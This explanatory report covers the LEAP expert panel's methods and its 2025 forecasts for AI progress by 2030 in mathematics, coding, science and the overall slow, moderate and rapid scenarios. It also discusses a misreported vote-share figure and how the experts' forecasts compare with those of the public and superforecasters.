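# What AI experts on the LEAP panel forecast for AI capabilities by 2030

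## Who is on the panel and how its forecasts are made, from June 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey that asks specialists for numerical forecasts about artificial intelligence, such as how high AI systems will score on a given test by a given date, or how likely they are to help solve a famous problem in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions and how accurate those predictions are, launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. About once a month, FRI sends out a new wave of questions, usually five or six on one theme. The tenth wave, which FRI describes in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. Three separate groups answer: experts, "superforecasters" (people with a record of very accurate predictions)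 and members of the US public.

When LEAP began, the heads of AI companies were predicting human-level AI within a few years, while some economists expected only a modest gain in productivity. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the white paper on the project's method, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain that such claims rarely lead to forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. FRI wanted an ongoing record of precise forecasts from the people policymakers would be most likely to consult.

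Researchers had surveyed AI experts before, mostly by writing to authors of papers at machine learning conferences. AI Impacts, a research group, ran the largest of these surveys in 2023, with 2,778 respondents. In its *FAQ* on the method, AI Impacts says it wrote to every author it could reach from a set of top publication venues and kept the topic vague in the invitation, to limit the bias from only interested people replying. About 15% replied.

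Murphy and colleagues find several faults in this earlier work. Conference authors are a narrow sample that includes few economists or policy researchers. A one-off survey cannot follow how a person's views change. If a question is vague, two forecasters who disagreed can both claim to have been right, and if everyone receives the same payment, careless forecasters are paid as much as careful ones. Nobody can check a forecast for 2040 in time to use it, so LEAP mixes distant questions with near ones, some due as early as the end of 2025, in the hope that accuracy on the near ones will show whose long-range views deserve trust. This may not work, since an earlier FRI study, which the white paper cites, found no link between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs in a previous forecasting tournament.

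### How FRI found its experts

By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one of the first three waves. Policy researchers were the largest group.

| Group | On the panel | On FRI's invitation lists | Took part from those lists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Economists | 68 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
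| AI policy researchers | 119 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 339 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The columns do not match exactly because the panel count groups people by their current job, while the other columns group them by the list on which FRI found their name. A much-cited academic who now works at an AI company is therefore counted in different rows in different columns. The 280 probably fall short of 339 because the lists leave out people whom other invitees recommended.

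To find computer scientists, FRI started with the 200 most-cited authors in the field, then added 100 heavily cited researchers earlier in their careers and the lead authors of the papers that reviewers had rated highest at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the main machine learning conferences. It drew economists from the most-cited writers on growth and technological change and from a standing panel of prominent US economists. It looked for industry staff among the named contributors to leading AI models and among technical employees of AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy researchers, it listed 62 think tanks, or programmes within them, and picked five people at random from each. It later widened most of these lists because too few people had signed up. It also asked invitees to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

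Parts of the panel are eminent. Ten of the computer scientists are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI, and 54 of the 68 economists are professors. But only 20 of the 76 industry panelists work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so few people on the panel have seen unreleased systems. Murphy and colleagues also mention that several panel members skip questions on which they have inside information.

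Panelists also drop out, with expert completions falling by 23% between Wave 1 and Wave 2, but by only 4% between Wave 2 and Wave 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) report counts 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first wave and the eighth, which ran in April and May 2026.

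### The superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 took part. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a 2010s forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* notes that their record comes from geopolitical questions. FRI hopes to learn from LEAP whether general forecasting skill or specialist knowledge matters more in forecasting AI.

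The public panel has about 1,400 US adults. Most had already worked on demanding FRI projects that lasted several weeks. FRI then recruited extra Republicans over 50 and extra people without a college degree, because the first round had brought in too few of either. It weights the panel's answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. The weighting doesn't correct for members' patience with forecasting surveys, so they are probably more attentive than the general public. To check whether weak forecasters were distorting the public's answers, FRI split 832 members with a known track record into a more accurate and a less accurate half and compared their views on AI. The two halves did not differ significantly on half of the forecasts. On the rest, the more accurate half expected less progress somewhat more often than it expected more.

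### Who is over-represented, and what weighting does about it

The experts who answered differed from those FRI invited, most notably in their ties to Effective Altruism and to the top AI labs. Effective Altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good, and many of its members work on the dangers of advanced AI. People with ties to it made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents, though FRI included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or global catastrophic risks in this category. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents. Respondents were also three years younger on average, at 37, and more often lived in North America. They were similar to the invitees in seniority and citations.

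FRI corrects for this with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. It gives each respondent a weight, then repeatedly adjusts the weights, one trait at a time, until the weighted sample matches the original invitation list on experience, age, gender, continent, education, ties to Effective Altruism and employment at a top lab all at once. In effect, this gives lab employees more weight and people with ties to Effective Altruism less, so that they make up 16% and 12% of the weighted sample. FRI also gives each of the four professional groups a quarter of the total weight, whatever its size.

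Weighting barely changes the results. Murphy and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted medians for every forecast and measured the gap in standard deviations, which describe how widely individual answers spread. For experts, the typical gap was zero in each of the three waves, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations. Weighting shifts a median only when the people who gain weight answer differently from those who lose it, so either these groups gave similar answers or the corrections cancelled out.

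That is reassuring about the traits FRI measured, but it is little evidence about the traits FRI didn't measure. The method assumes that the lab employees who took part, about 27 people or 8% of the panel of 339, think like those who ignored the invitation. If the busiest staff at the leading companies hold different views from colleagues with time for a monthly survey, weighting can't correct for the difference. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this general limitation, and also that some experts may hold views that nobody on their lists holds. The lists also reflect a choice about who counts as an expert. When each group gets equal weight, economists and policy researchers supply half of the "expert" forecast, even on a question about a mathematics test.

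### Pay and scoring

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 a survey. Superforecasters get half that, and members of the public get $8 a survey. In the first three waves, the median time spent on each survey was 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters and 29 for members of the public. FRI pays these fees regardless of forecast quality and awards additional prizes for accuracy and for the best written explanations.

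To award the accuracy prizes FRI uses "proper" scoring rules, under which a forecaster can expect to do best by stating an honest belief. For the probability of an event it uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where 1 stands for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". Low scores are good. Take an expert who really believes an event has a 23% chance and reports some probability *p*. The score this expert should expect is

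0.23 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.77 × *p*²

which is smallest when *p* is 0.23. The honest answer gives an expected score of about 0.18. Rounding down to zero gives 0.23, and retreating to 50% gives 0.25.

Many LEAP questions ask for a quantity instead. Experts answer these with a quantile forecast, which consists of three values that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For the lowest value, the scoring rule penalises an overestimate three times as much as an underestimate of the same size, which encourages forecasters to give a number that the outcome will exceed three times in four. For the highest value, it penalises an underestimate three times as much as an overestimate, and for the middle value it penalises both equally.

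The accuracy prizes are a weaker incentive for careful forecasting than they sound. Large prizes for a few top scorers can tempt people into extreme forecasts, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can win an accuracy prize on a 2030 question until the answer is known. Until then, careful work on the long-range questions depends mostly on the fee, the prizes for explanations and the experts' own pride.

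### How to read a LEAP number

FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, makes a good example. In Wave 1 FRI asked for the highest score any AI model would reach on it by 1 January 2031. Each expert gave three values, and the middle one is that expert's central forecast. Put all the central forecasts in order, count off half of the total weight, and you arrive at the "median expert", who is a position in the line and may be a different person on every question. Here are three statements that are easy to confuse:

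- The median expert forecasts 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. This 75% is a test score. Half of the experts, by weight, expected that score or less, and half expected that score or more.
- 23% of experts forecast at least 90%. This is a head count of people whose central forecast was that high. An expert with a central forecast of 80% is not among them, even if that expert thinks 90% quite possible. So it would be wrong to report that experts see a 23% chance of a score of 90%. (The count is also slightly approximate, since FRI counts answers of exactly 90% at half their weight.)
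- An expert gives an event a 23% chance. Now the figure is a probability, and it belongs to one person. If that person's judgement is sound, about 23 out of every 100 events given this chance will happen.

LEAP reports two kinds of range. One is the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the experts' central forecasts and shows how much they disagree. The other comes from the low and high values that experts also gave, and the gap between the medians of these values shows how unsure a typical expert is. For the share of US working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median forecast was 18%, the interquartile range was 9% to 30%, and the median low and high values were 9% and 28%.

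### What counts as the answer

Every scored question has resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for what will count as the answer. For FrontierMath, the answer is the score that Epoch AI reports. If Epoch AI stops reporting, FRI will decide with the help of at least three specialists from outside the panel, and it may adjust the result if a model turns out to have trained on the problems. Despite these rules, FRI threw out a Wave 3 question about AI in school lessons because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

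Other questions have no outside measure, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) relies on the panel's own judgment. Wave 8 included both kinds of question. FRI asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, which the evaluation group METR measures. It also asked in what year more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. An expert who expects such a system in 2032, but doesn't expect most panelists to agree that it exists until 2040, should answer 2040.

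The Wave 1 question on overall progress works in the same way. Forecasters predict what percentage of panelists will choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. An answer of 23% for "rapid" is a predicted share of the vote. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that reading it as the chance of rapid progress is a mistake. Forecasters also had to guess who would be voting. FRI told them that 40% of the panel were computer scientists and 10% were economists, but among the 339 experts it later reported, the shares were 22% and 20%.

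## What experts forecast in 2025 for mathematics, coding and science

The median expert on the panel forecast that by 2030 AI would solve three quarters of a set of very hard mathematics problems, but only a third of the hardest problems in a contest programming test. The experts gave AI a one in five chance of solving, or helping to solve, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by then. These forecasts come from LEAP's first four waves, which ran from June to December 2025.

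### FrontierMath

The Wave 1 question on FrontierMath covered the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of problems written by expert mathematicians. A guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Tier 1, a quarter of the problems, is at the level of a mathematics olympiad or a very strong undergraduate. Tier 2, half of the problems, needs serious graduate-level knowledge, and Tier 3, the last quarter, needs an expert in the right specialism. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, whose problems could take an expert weeks or months, but the Wave 1 question leaves it out.

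FRI told panelists that the best score in April 2025 was 19%, by OpenAI's o4-mini. Murphy and colleagues give these forecasts:

| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Typical low and high values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27% to 38% | 23% and 41% |
| 2027 | 55% | 41% to 70% | 38% and 70% |
| 2030 | 75% | 60% to 90% | 52% and 93% |

A quarter of experts expected a score of 60% or less in 2030, while 23% of experts expected at least 90%, which FRI defines as saturation. But half of the experts saw at least a one-in-four chance of a score of 93% or higher that year.

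A model could score 75% by solving everything in Tiers 1 and 2 and nothing in Tier 3. But in March 2025 another OpenAI model, o3-mini, solved 15.6% of Tier 1, 6.8% of Tier 2 and 5.8% of Tier 3, so it did almost as well on the specialist problems in Tier 3 as on the graduate-level ones in Tier 2.

Experts with high forecasts mostly pointed to how quickly scores had risen on other tests. One noted that scores on MATH, an older set of competition problems, went from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024. Another cited GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that was very hard for models in late 2023, but on which they scored near the maximum within two years. High forecasters also thought that mathematics suits the way companies train models, since a computer can often check an answer and reward the model for getting it right. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length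 before they answer, were still new, and some experts expected that letting them run for longer would be enough to raise scores.

Forecasters who gave low estimates thought the fastest gains were already over. One mathematician called language models "linguistic pattern-replication machines" and argued that advanced mathematics needs creativity that doesn't come from patterns in language. Others pointed to a shortage of good training material, especially records of how mathematicians reason their way to a proof. Some doubted that companies would still care about the test after 2028.

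One forecaster who gave a low forecast also questioned the comparison with older tests. They argued that many of those were designed to be just within reach of the AI systems of their day, whereas FrontierMath is meant to test the limits of human ability, so its scores may not climb in the same way. The objection is fair for Tier 3 but much weaker for Tier 1, whose olympiad-style problems resemble those models had already learned to solve.

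In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update to the test that addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Under LEAP's rules, if Epoch AI changes the original problems, FRI will, if possible, arrange for someone to test leading models on the April 2025 version. A model that correctly solved a problem whose stored answer was wrong would then lose the point, so a score of 90% could be harder to reach on the old version than on the new one.

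### The Millennium Prize Problems

In Wave 2, FRI asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of the hardest unsolved problems in mathematics and offered $1 million for each. By July 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The other six are the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and two problems that come from physics, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and on Yang–Mills theory.

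The experts' median probability was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. They disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 10% to 50% for 2030 and from 30% to 81% for 2040. A tenth of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 95% or more, and another tenth put it at 10% or less.

The nearer forecasts are hardly higher than history alone would suggest. One problem fell in the first 25 years. If solutions keep arriving at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more within *t* years is

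1 − e^(−*t*/25)

Counting from September 2025, this rate gives a 9% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The rate is based on only one success, and it covers solutions with or without AI. Even so, the median expert's forecast was clearly above these figures only for 2040.

The answer is "yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. FRI will judge the help by asking five mathematicians who specialise in the field. A majority must agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

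Forecasters who gave high estimates tended to count any AI help that meaningfully speeds up the research. Those who gave low estimates read "substantially assist" more strictly, and the question's wording supports their reading. Under that wording, an AI that saved a mathematician two years of calculation would not count if the mathematician could have finished without it.

Many forecasters who gave low probabilities also relied on the rules of the prize. The institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before it awards the money, and it took more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. These forecasters concluded that a "yes" by 2027 or 2030 was almost impossible, however good AI became. But FRI's criteria require a report that someone has found a solution and don't mention the award, so a statement from the institute before the award could be enough. Some of the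 low forecasts for 2030 may therefore reflect the institute's caution more than doubts about AI.

Experts also disagreed about whether language models can produce new concepts. One mathematician wrote that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that a top mathematician would find easy. Skeptics were not impressed by gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because contestants solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known methods, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem. Several experts who gave low forecasts thought that solving a Millennium problem would require an entirely new kind of AI system.

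Experts with high forecasts expected gradual improvements to be enough, especially if models worked with mathematicians and with proof-checking software such as Lean. One compared the Riemann hypothesis to the four-colour theorem, which people proved by recasting it in a form a computer could check. On this view, a person could supply the new idea. The result would still count under the question's terms as long as AI's contribution was original and indispensable.

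Many also relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. A panelist who gave a low forecast cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them. Hassabis's remark concerned unpublished work that panelists could not check, so it was weaker evidence than they took it for.

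### Coding and general reasoning

FRI asked about difficult programming in Wave 4 because AI that can do it might speed up AI development. It chose the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made of programming contest problems. Its creators keep adding new problems so that models can't have memorised the answers. In early tests without external tools, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Models did well when the main work was writing the code, but badly when they had to find a subtle algorithm or handle many special cases.

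The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented on the post that, when the question was asked, the top four models had each solved one of the 15 problems in the set. Each problem was worth almost 7 percentage points, so the experts' forecasts amount to about two problems in 2026 and five by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five soon after the survey closed.

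Contest problems are short and self-contained, unlike most programming work. A Wave 3 question included SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults that users have reported in real software. FRI combined it with both parts of FrontierMath and with ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Its purpose was to compare closed models, which only their makers control, with open ones, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Panelists saw these scores from September 2025:

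| Test | Best closed model | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | 24.8% | 2.1% |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 8.3% | 0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.8% | 65.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 16% | 1.3% |
| Average | 30.0% | 17.2% |

Experts forecast only the average, half of which is mathematics. For the best closed models, the median forecast was 35% for the end of 2025, 50% for 2027 and 70% for 2030. For open models, it was 20%, 37% and 53%. None of these figures is a forecast for coding.

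The average can still give a rough idea of what experts had in mind. To average 70% across the four tests, closed models that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and 75% on FrontierMath's easier Tiers 1 to 3 (the median forecast in Wave 1) would need to average about 53% on Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2. One expert described such a pattern, with steady gains on SWE-bench and Tiers 1 to 3 and slower progress on the other two. Others expected far more, including one who thought that every test on which models already scored above 1% would almost certainly be saturated by 2030. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists a score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, from November 2026.

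Most of the experts' written reasons were about the gap between closed and open models. Experts who expected it to last pointed to the cost of computing power and private data, and one estimated that open models had trailed by 6 to 22 months. Those who expected it to narrow thought that open developers would copy the closed companies' methods, or that both kinds of model would score close to the maximum on these four tests. The gap in scores would then shrink even if closed models stayed well ahead on tasks the tests don't measure.

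### Which weaknesses experts expected to last

A model can improve on tests and still be unreliable at ordinary work. In Wave 1, FRI asked panelists to name the main cognitive limitations of current AI and sorted their answers into seven groups. In Wave 2, it asked what share of LEAP's experts would call each group of limitations serious at the end of 2030, meaning it still holds back AI's economic value or real-world effect. FRI gave no 2025 figure for comparison. It will settle the question by polling the panel in January 2031.

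| Limitation | Median forecast of the share who will call it serious | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience and noticing its own errors | 55% | 30% to 70% |
| Robotics and dealing with the physical world | 50% | 30% to 75% |
| Handling tasks unlike its training | 50% | 25% to 60% |
| False or invented information | 35% | 20% to 60% |
| Shallow reasoning outside mathematics and code | 30% | 20% to 57% |
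| Working with other AI systems | 30% | 10% to 40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10% to 40% |

The ranges are wide, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no consensus that any one of the seven would be serious. Experts came closest to agreeing about memory, which most considered solvable. Some pointed out, though, that systems were still far from being able to work on something for years, as a human specialist does. Many thought that working with other systems mainly required common technical standards, which companies had good commercial reasons to develop.

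Few experts were optimistic about overcoming the limitation at the top of the table, which the survey called "limited metacognition and continual learning". Experts wrote that models can't detect gaps in their own knowledge, so they fail to correct themselves or request help when they should. One expert saw no way to fix this with reinforcement learning (training by reward), which many experts with high forecasts were counting on in mathematics. For robotics, the main obstacle was data, because developers have to collect it by putting robots into real settings, which is hard to do on a large scale. Optimists replied that a driverless Waymo taxi is already a kind of robot.

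The disagreement about invented information was more about how much reliability people need than about the technology. Some thought search tools and automatic checks would reduce errors enough that only a minority of experts would still worry about them. Others expected the remaining errors to matter a great deal in medicine and law.

### Scientific papers and new drugs

FRI's two science questions in Wave 2 measure how much people use AI as well as what it can do. The first asked what percentage of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030. A paper counts if its abstract contains any term from a list of AI keywords, such as "deep neural network". In 2022 the share was 3% in physics and medicine and 2% in materials science. For 2030 the median expert forecast 25% in physics, with the middle half of forecasts between 15% and 50%. The median was 30% in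 both materials science (15% to 60%) and medicine (20% to 50%).

That is roughly a tenfold rise in eight years, about as large as the rise over the previous 37 years. High forecasters noted that most of the earlier growth came after 2015 and that the 2022 figures predated the spread of chatbots. They expected medicine to use AI to read scans and materials scientists to use it to search through possible compounds. Low forecasters doubted that theoretical physicists would use it much, and thought that many medical papers, such as case reports, would not need it.

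Some experts who gave low forecasts still expected enormous use of AI. They argued that AI would become as ordinary as the computer, which nobody mentions in an abstract. The measure doesn't count the work of a physicist who relies on AI every day without saying so, though it does count a paper that only criticises AI. It also counts a minor use the same as a major discovery. In mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of new preprints acknowledged some use of AI by August 2026, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

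In the other science question, experts forecast what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from drugs that AI had helped to discover. For 2030, "recently approved" means approved in 2029 or later. The starting figure was 0%, because no such drug had reached the US market. The median expert forecast 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. The middle half of forecasts for 2030 ranged from 2.2% to 10%.

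Clinical trials limit the 2030 figure, whatever AI can do in the laboratory. FRI told panelists that a successful drug takes 10.5 years on average to get from its first human trial to approval. It defined an AI-discovered drug as one whose development relied on AI abilities that arrived after 2022. At the average pace, a drug that entered trials in 2023 would be approved in 2033 or 2034. To reach 5% by 2030, some drugs would have to move much faster than average, or FRI would have to apply its definition loosely. At least one expert assumed that FRI would do so and count earlier machine learning.

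High forecasters were encouraged by the first trials of AI-discovered drugs, where 80% to 90% passed Phase I, compared with about 40% to 65% historically. Low forecasters replied that the advantage disappeared in Phase II, where about 40% succeeded, much like other drugs. Phase I mainly tests whether a drug is safe and Phase II whether it works, so these results gave little reason to think that AI was choosing more effective drugs. The sample was also small, with only 24 molecules having been through Phase I by the end of 2023.

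One forecaster who gave a low forecast started from the claim that AI had discovered 9% of the drugs entering trials. The claim probably came from a misreading of FRI's background notes, which cited a 2022 study of about 160 AI drug programmes. Fifteen of those programmes, or about 9%, had a product in trials, but that figure doesn't measure AI's share of all the drugs being tested.

Because the question is about sales, the answer also depends on how well each AI-discovered drug sells. In the third year after approval, the median new drug earns $260 million, but the mean is $600 million because a few best-sellers earn far more than the rest. A single AI-discovered best-seller could lift the 2030 figure well above 5%, while several successful treatments for rare diseases might barely change it.

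## What the 2025 forecasts said about overall progress, and how far the panels differed

The three scenarios in the Wave 1 question on overall progress describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it that way. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional in 2025 and costs no more to run than the professional's pay for the same hours.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
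|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems | Runs labs, with human assistants, that quickly improve solar cells or fusion parts | Cuts years of research to months, weeks or days, and finds tailor-made cancer cures |
| Freelance software jobs | Does about half of those that take a person 8 hours | Does almost all that take up to 5 days | Outperforms every human freelancer |
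| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Managing tasks | Household errands of up to an hour | Business projects lasting several days | Runs a publishing company or film studio like a very able chief executive |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

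FRI acknowledged that progress could be fast in some rows and slow in others, and asked for the best match overall. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. The median for rapid was 20%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 10% to 30%.

Experts who gave rapid progress a high figure mostly extended recent trends. One cited METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can handle was growing 4- to 10-fold a year, which would let AI handle tasks lasting weeks or months by the late 2020s. Many also expected AI to speed up its own development. Experts who leaned towards slow progress expected shortages of energy and good training data, and many thought that even the moderate scenario would need a new kind of AI system. One expert saw no reason to expect rapid progress based on the two and a half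 years after ChatGPT's release, while another thought the gains in that period were immense.

### The comparison with company leaders

Murphy and colleagues used the 23% to argue that experts expect much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk of xAI was almost certain that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030.

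The white paper sums up the leaders' view as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, but Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom it also quotes, gave a later range. In August 2025 he expected general intelligence in five to ten years, possibly closer to five, so 2030 at the earliest.

Murphy and colleagues concede that these claims are not directly comparable with LEAP's questions. The rapid scenario also requires more than some of the claims predict. An expert who agreed with Altman could still doubt that robots would be fixing plumbing by 2030, and so choose the moderate scenario.

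Several experts explained why they distrusted the leaders' dates. One pointed to Musk's long record of overpromising on self-driving cars. Another argued that when AI speeds up most of a process, the steps it can't do limit the overall pace more, and that many of these bottlenecks will become visible only after the other steps have sped up.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

The first version of FRI's white paper, in November 2025, misreported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, when the question asks for a share of the panel's vote. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake, and a writer called titotal analysed it there in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

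Two forecasters with very different expectations can give the same answer to this question. One might be sure that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid", and so see almost no chance that a majority will. The other might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist chooses "rapid" and a 77% chance that none does, which also gives an expected share of 23%.

The answer can also differ from the forecaster's own probability. In an example based on titotal's, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, 90% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The share of votes to expect is

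0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

so anyone who read this answer as a probability would overstate the forecaster's belief by more than half. The best answer even depends on the scoring rule. A rule based on squared errors, which titotal understands FRI to use, rewards the average, 36%. A rule based on the plain size of the error would reward 20%, the likelier of the two outcomes.

Probably few panelists did this arithmetic during the survey. The question is more than three pages long, nearly all of it descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. So some answers are probably forecasts of the vote and others are personal probabilities, and nobody can tell which are which.

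FRI corrected the wording in three places, and the white paper now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". But FRI defended the question because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives it a result to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger of FRI also argued that the panel as a whole is more trustworthy than any one member, such as a stubborn expert who would call progress rapid whatever happened. titotal replied that a single question can't separate what people think about AI from what they think about the panel, and proposed also asking panelists for their own probabilities.

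FRI was already doing that in another survey, which began in October 2025. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked each person in a separate sample how likely each scenario was. The "AI experts" in that sample are industry staff and policy researchers.

| Group | What FRI asked for | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Share of votes | 28% | 49% | 23% |
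| Economists | Own probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | Own probability | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | Own probability | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | Own probability | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61%, while LEAP's experts expected the two to get 72% of the vote. The difference in wording may not explain the gap. In February 2026, LEAP used a shortened version of the economics survey, and its experts' median probability for rapid progress was 20%, with the middle half of answers between 10% and 30%. Those figures exactly match the vote shares the panel forecast in Wave 1. The most likely explanation is that many experts had given their own probability in Wave 1, but the match could also be a coincidence, since AI had advanced in the meantime and some panelists had left.

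The contrast with company leaders survives the mistake. Asked directly, none of these groups treated rapid progress by 2030 as the most likely outcome.

Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario was far too ambitious to be the lowest option. It has robots loading dishwashers by the end of 2030. In late 2025, forecasters on the public site Metaculus expected a reliable general household robot in mid-2032, and an optimistic analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley expected one in about 2035. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes still had to choose it.

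The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Metaculus question sets conditions that the scenario doesn't, and a scenario can be the best match even if one part of it doesn't come true. Still, calling this much progress "slow" may have led forecasters to treat it as a minimum. Murphy and colleagues added to the confusion by summarizing the slow scenario as a plateau close to current abilities. In 2025 that was a poor description of a world where AI can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs and robots do housework.

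### How much of the spread is disagreement

Imagine picking one LEAP expert at random, then picking one outcome at random from the range that expert thinks possible. The result could vary because each expert is unsure, and because the experts disagree. Statisticians can separate the two with the law of total variance, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' mean forecasts

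If half of the experts expected a FrontierMath score of 65% and the other half expected 85%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, each expert's own variance would be 10², or 100. Both means are 10 points from the overall mean of 75%, so disagreement between experts would add another 100, or half of the total variance.

Murphy and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each expert's low, middle and high values. Across all the questions that asked for these three values, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement among them for 51%. These figures depend somewhat on the shape of the curve, because three values give little information about the outcomes an expert thinks very unlikely.

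For FrontierMath in 2030, the published ranges allow a rough estimate. The typical low and high values were 41 points apart, while the middle half of the central forecasts covered 30 points. Variance grows with the square of the width, so each expert's own uncertainty would account for about

41² / (41² + 30²) ≈ 65%

This treats both spreads as bell curves, which is only roughly right when many forecasts are close to the maximum of 100%. But it suggests that the experts were closer to each other on mathematics than their wide ranges might imply.

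On at least one question, about the share of US working hours that generative AI will assist, disagreement between experts accounted for a larger share of the variance in forecasts for later dates. The experts' own uncertainty made up 65% of the variance for 2025, but only 53% for 2030. Experts were less sure about the later date, but the differences between their central forecasts grew even faster than their uncertainty.

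### How the public and the superforecasters compare

Murphy and colleagues found 68 forecasts in the first three waves where a higher or lower figure clearly meant more AI progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%, and the two groups did not differ significantly in the other 9% (the percentages add up to 101% because of rounding). The 68 forecasts are far from separate pieces of evidence, because they come from only 14 questions, with FRI counting each date and each of the three values as a forecast. Some concern investment or the use of AI rather than its abilities.

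FRI uses Cliff's delta to measure how far apart two groups are. Across all possible pairs of one expert and one member of the public, it is the share in which the expert expects more progress minus the share in which the member of the public does. The average for experts and the public was 0.16, a modest gap. If there are no ties, the expert expects more progress in 58% of pairs and the member of the public in 42%.

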